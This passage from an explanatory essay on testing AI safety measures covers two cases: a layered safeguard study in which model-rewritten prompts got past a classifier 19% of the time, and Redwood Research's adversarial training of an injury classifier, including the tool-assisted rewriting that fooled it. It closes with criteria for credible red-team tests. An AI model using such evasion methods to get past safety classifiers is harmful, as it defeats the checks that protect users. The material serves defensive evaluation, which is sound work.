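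Most of the protection came from one layer, a separate model that classifies prompts and answers. It cut the success rate of the main attack from 74% to 3%. Five of the other six layers had no measurable effect. The researchers then tried a different attack, in which a language model rewrites its own prompts, with a thirtieth of the search budget. This got past the classifier 19% of the time. Either result alone would give a misleading picture of the classifier. It stopped most attacks of both kinds, but nobody knows how it would do against a third kind.

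Whether 19% is good enough depends on what happens when an attack succeeds. That rate would be acceptable for a measure that blocks rude answers, particularly if the operator can close the accounts of people who keep trying, but not for one that has to prevent even a single catastrophe.

### Redwood's injury filter

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, applied this harder standard in an early alignment project. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) tested whether adversarial training could make a system avoid a certain kind of failure altogether. The project used injuries in fiction as a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. A language model reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth, which must not introduce an injury to any character. A second model, the classifier, reads each proposed sentence and blocks it if it seems to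 introduce one.

They first trained the classifier on about 166,000 passages that paid contractors had labeled. Most of the passages were fan fiction with continuations by the language model. They then attacked the classifier and retrained it in three rounds.

1. Contractors wrote stories by hand that contained an injury but that the classifier rated as safe.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased these stories, and the team kept the paraphrases that still fooled the classifier.
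3. Contractors rewrote injurious stories with a tool that highlighted the words most likely to affect the classifier's score and suggested replacements, ranked by how much they would lower it.

The attackers could write anything, with no limit like ε. After each round, the team replaced some of the ordinary training passages with the new adversarial ones, so that every version of the classifier learned from the same number of passages.

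| Average time to find an adversarial example | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The team also set the classifier to block any sentence it rated more than about 0.2% likely to be injurious. This made it reject around a quarter of harmless sentences, but the language model could generate replacements, and raters thought the filtered stories were about as good as the unfiltered ones. On 100,033 ordinary passages, 2,447 of which were injurious, the original and final classifiers each missed two injuries. Adversarial training therefore made no measurable difference to the miss rate on ordinary passages, although with so few misses the test could not have detected a modest one.

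Ziegler and colleagues wrote in the paper that they had not eliminated failures completely. They later said that their first public announcement had been too positive for fairly weak results. They had hoped to build a system that never failed as far as anyone could tell, and they fell well short. After publication, one of the team spent about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool and produced a story in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%, low enough to let the story through.

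The team suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning to recognize signs of the contractors' attacks. If so, it had the same fault as the image detectors of 2017, which learned the traces of old attacks. They also thought the contractors' instructions had hurt the training. The contractors had to get the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the story, so they mostly wrote ambiguous cases, and the classifier never trained on the worst ones.

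Some critics said nobody should have been surprised, given a decade of failed image defenses. Others thought the fairer comparison was with earlier projects in which people wrote texts to fool language models. Nate Thomas, a co-author of the paper, agreed with the second group and said a similar model from Meta had seemed substantially less robust than Redwood's. That is one person's impression of a single model. Still, while Redwood's project looks like another failure when compared with image defenses, doubling the attacker's effort may have been good progress compared with other text classifiers of the time.

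The project partly supports the argument from the broken defenses. A careful team that paid people to attack its own classifier was still too optimistic at first. But its published figures gave the time an attacker needed, and nobody who read "26 minutes" could have thought the classifier was secure, so they were not wrong in the way that thermometer encoding's 79% was. The team also corrected itself, which is rare among the image defenses. It did not think it had shown that adversarial training fails, since it had used a small model and had retrained it only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks.

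### What a credible test needs

These cases suggest requirements for a test of any safety measure, whether a filter, a probe or a training method. Several resemble the guidelines for image classifiers, but they have to work without a perturbation budget.

The test needs a stated threat model with a realistic attacker. Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers who write security papers to name at least one real system and to state what an attacker could submit to it, where the attacker's starting material comes from, and whether the defender can respond between attempts. If the worry is a misaligned model rather than a person, the threat model should specify what the misaligned model can see and how many attempts it gets. It should also specify which failures count. Redwood's contractors and researchers attacked the same classifier with the same tool, but the contractors' examples described borderline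 injuries and the researchers' examples described obvious ones.

That difference is also a reason to use independent attackers who know how the measure works. They should know what the worst failure would look like, and their pay should depend on finding it. Several groups with different methods are better than one large group. In the results for the seven safeguards, a new kind of attack that took few resources got through six times as often as one that took many.

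The report should give the attackers' budget, meaning their time, money and number of tries, along with the result. Redwood reported that attackers without the tool took an average of 44 minutes to beat its final classifier, with a 95% confidence interval from 31 to 67 minutes. Readers can compare this with the time a real attacker would be willing to put in, which they can't do if they know only that testers found no failures. Budgets are only comparable between tests that use similar attacks. The report should also describe how the measure affects ordinary use, because a stack that refuses 83% of harmless prompts can look very safe.

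Finally, testers have to repeat the test of a safety measure after a change, including a change to the system it protects. When the researchers moved their seven safeguards to a second model, one safeguard that had slightly reduced the attack's success on the first model no longer did so, even on identical inputs. A company that replaces its model every few months but keeps the same filter can't rely on last year's test result.
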